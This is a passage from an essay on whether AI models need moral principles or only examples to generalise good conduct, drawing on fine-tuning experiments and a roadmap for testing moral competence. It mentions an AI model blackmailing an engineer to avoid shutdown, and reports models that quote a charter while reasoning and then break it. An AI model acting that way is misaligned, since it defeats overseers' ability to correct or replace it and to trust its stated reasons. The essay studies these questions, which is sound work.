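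Another of their experiments shows that a principle may teach little without cases. This time all the examples followed the charter, but they illustrated only five of its seven rules. Models that had read about the charter followed the other two rules 53 per cent of the time in one case, compared with 19 per cent for models that hadn't, and 37 per cent in another, compared with 26 per cent. The benefit was smaller still when the documents described these two rules without showing anyone following them.

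These results conflict less with Anthropic's than they seem to. Baines and colleagues used less additional training than companies do, and they warn that their methods may not represent current company practice. Their charter was also fictional, so the models' earlier training had not covered it. An explanation to Claude of why blackmail is wrong could build on the many discussions of blackmail already in its training data.

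### Acceptable answers and the right reasons

A model that refuses to blackmail anyone may do so for bad reasons. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. We have little reason to expect a model that performs well on familiar cases to perform well on new ones unless we know what its performance depends on.

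OpenAI admits that its models can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave badly in new situations. It says deliberative alignment helps but isn't a complete solution.

A model that gives moral reasons when asked may be imitating moral reasoning without understanding it, since its training text contains so much of it. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. In the shipping experiments, for example, the first model still endorsed the charter when asked about it after training on the 164 changed examples, and claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit. In another version of the experiment, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word while reasoning and then chose the cheapest ship anyway. Quine thought a rule guides people only if they can state it, and these models could state a rule perfectly well without being guided by it.

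Haas and colleagues recommend testing models for bad reasons as well as good ones. One way to expose bad reasons is to use a case that resembles a familiar wrong but lacks what makes it wrong. Suppose a woman carries a baby for her brother and his husband, conceived from a donor's egg and the husband's sperm. The description resembles the story of Julie and Mark but involves no incest. A model that condemned her and cited incest would be responding to the wrong thing, no matter how many ordinary cases of incest it had classified correctly. Testers could then change details that shouldn't matter, such as the names and the order of the sentences, and details that should, such as whether the woman had agreed.

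A model could pass such tests without principles. Haas and colleagues require the model to respond to morally relevant considerations, and particularists think people can do this by noticing what matters in each case, as Clare did with Sam.

Skill in applying principles would not be enough for moral competence either, because a model would also have to recognise which principles to reject. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way of training models to reason about whatever principles a user supplies, including ones they never saw in training. When answers were compared head-to-head under new principles, the trained models beat models that were only given the principles in their instructions 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of the time. This ability is useful, but a model that could apply any principle well could also apply Percival's, and tell a doctor to lie to a dying patient who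 asks for the truth.

### Why better results wouldn't show that principles are necessary

Suppose further experiments all supported Kutasov and colleagues' findings, and models always behaved better in new situations after learning the principles behind good conduct. Generalists would have good evidence that principles help, but they would still need an argument that nobody can be competent without them. A beginner may learn to ride a bicycle sooner if told to look where she wants to go, but plenty of people learn without this advice.

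The experiments also never include a learner with no exposure to moral principles. Like Delphi, the models trained only on examples had already learned from text that included plenty of moral advice. Their results, good or bad, therefore don't show how well a learner could do with cases alone.

Principles may also help people learn to judge, even if they play little part in how a competent judge thinks. The cheese experiment suggests that a principle can show a learner what a set of examples is meant to illustrate. Once she understands this, she may be able to judge new cases without the principle. Many more examples, chosen so that only one trait fit them all, might have had the same effect.

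Finally, the tests cover only a small part of morality. Nearly everyone agrees that a model shouldn't blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and developers have their own reasons for wanting models to accept replacement. A model with a perfect score on them might still misjudge whether Clare should stay with Sam.
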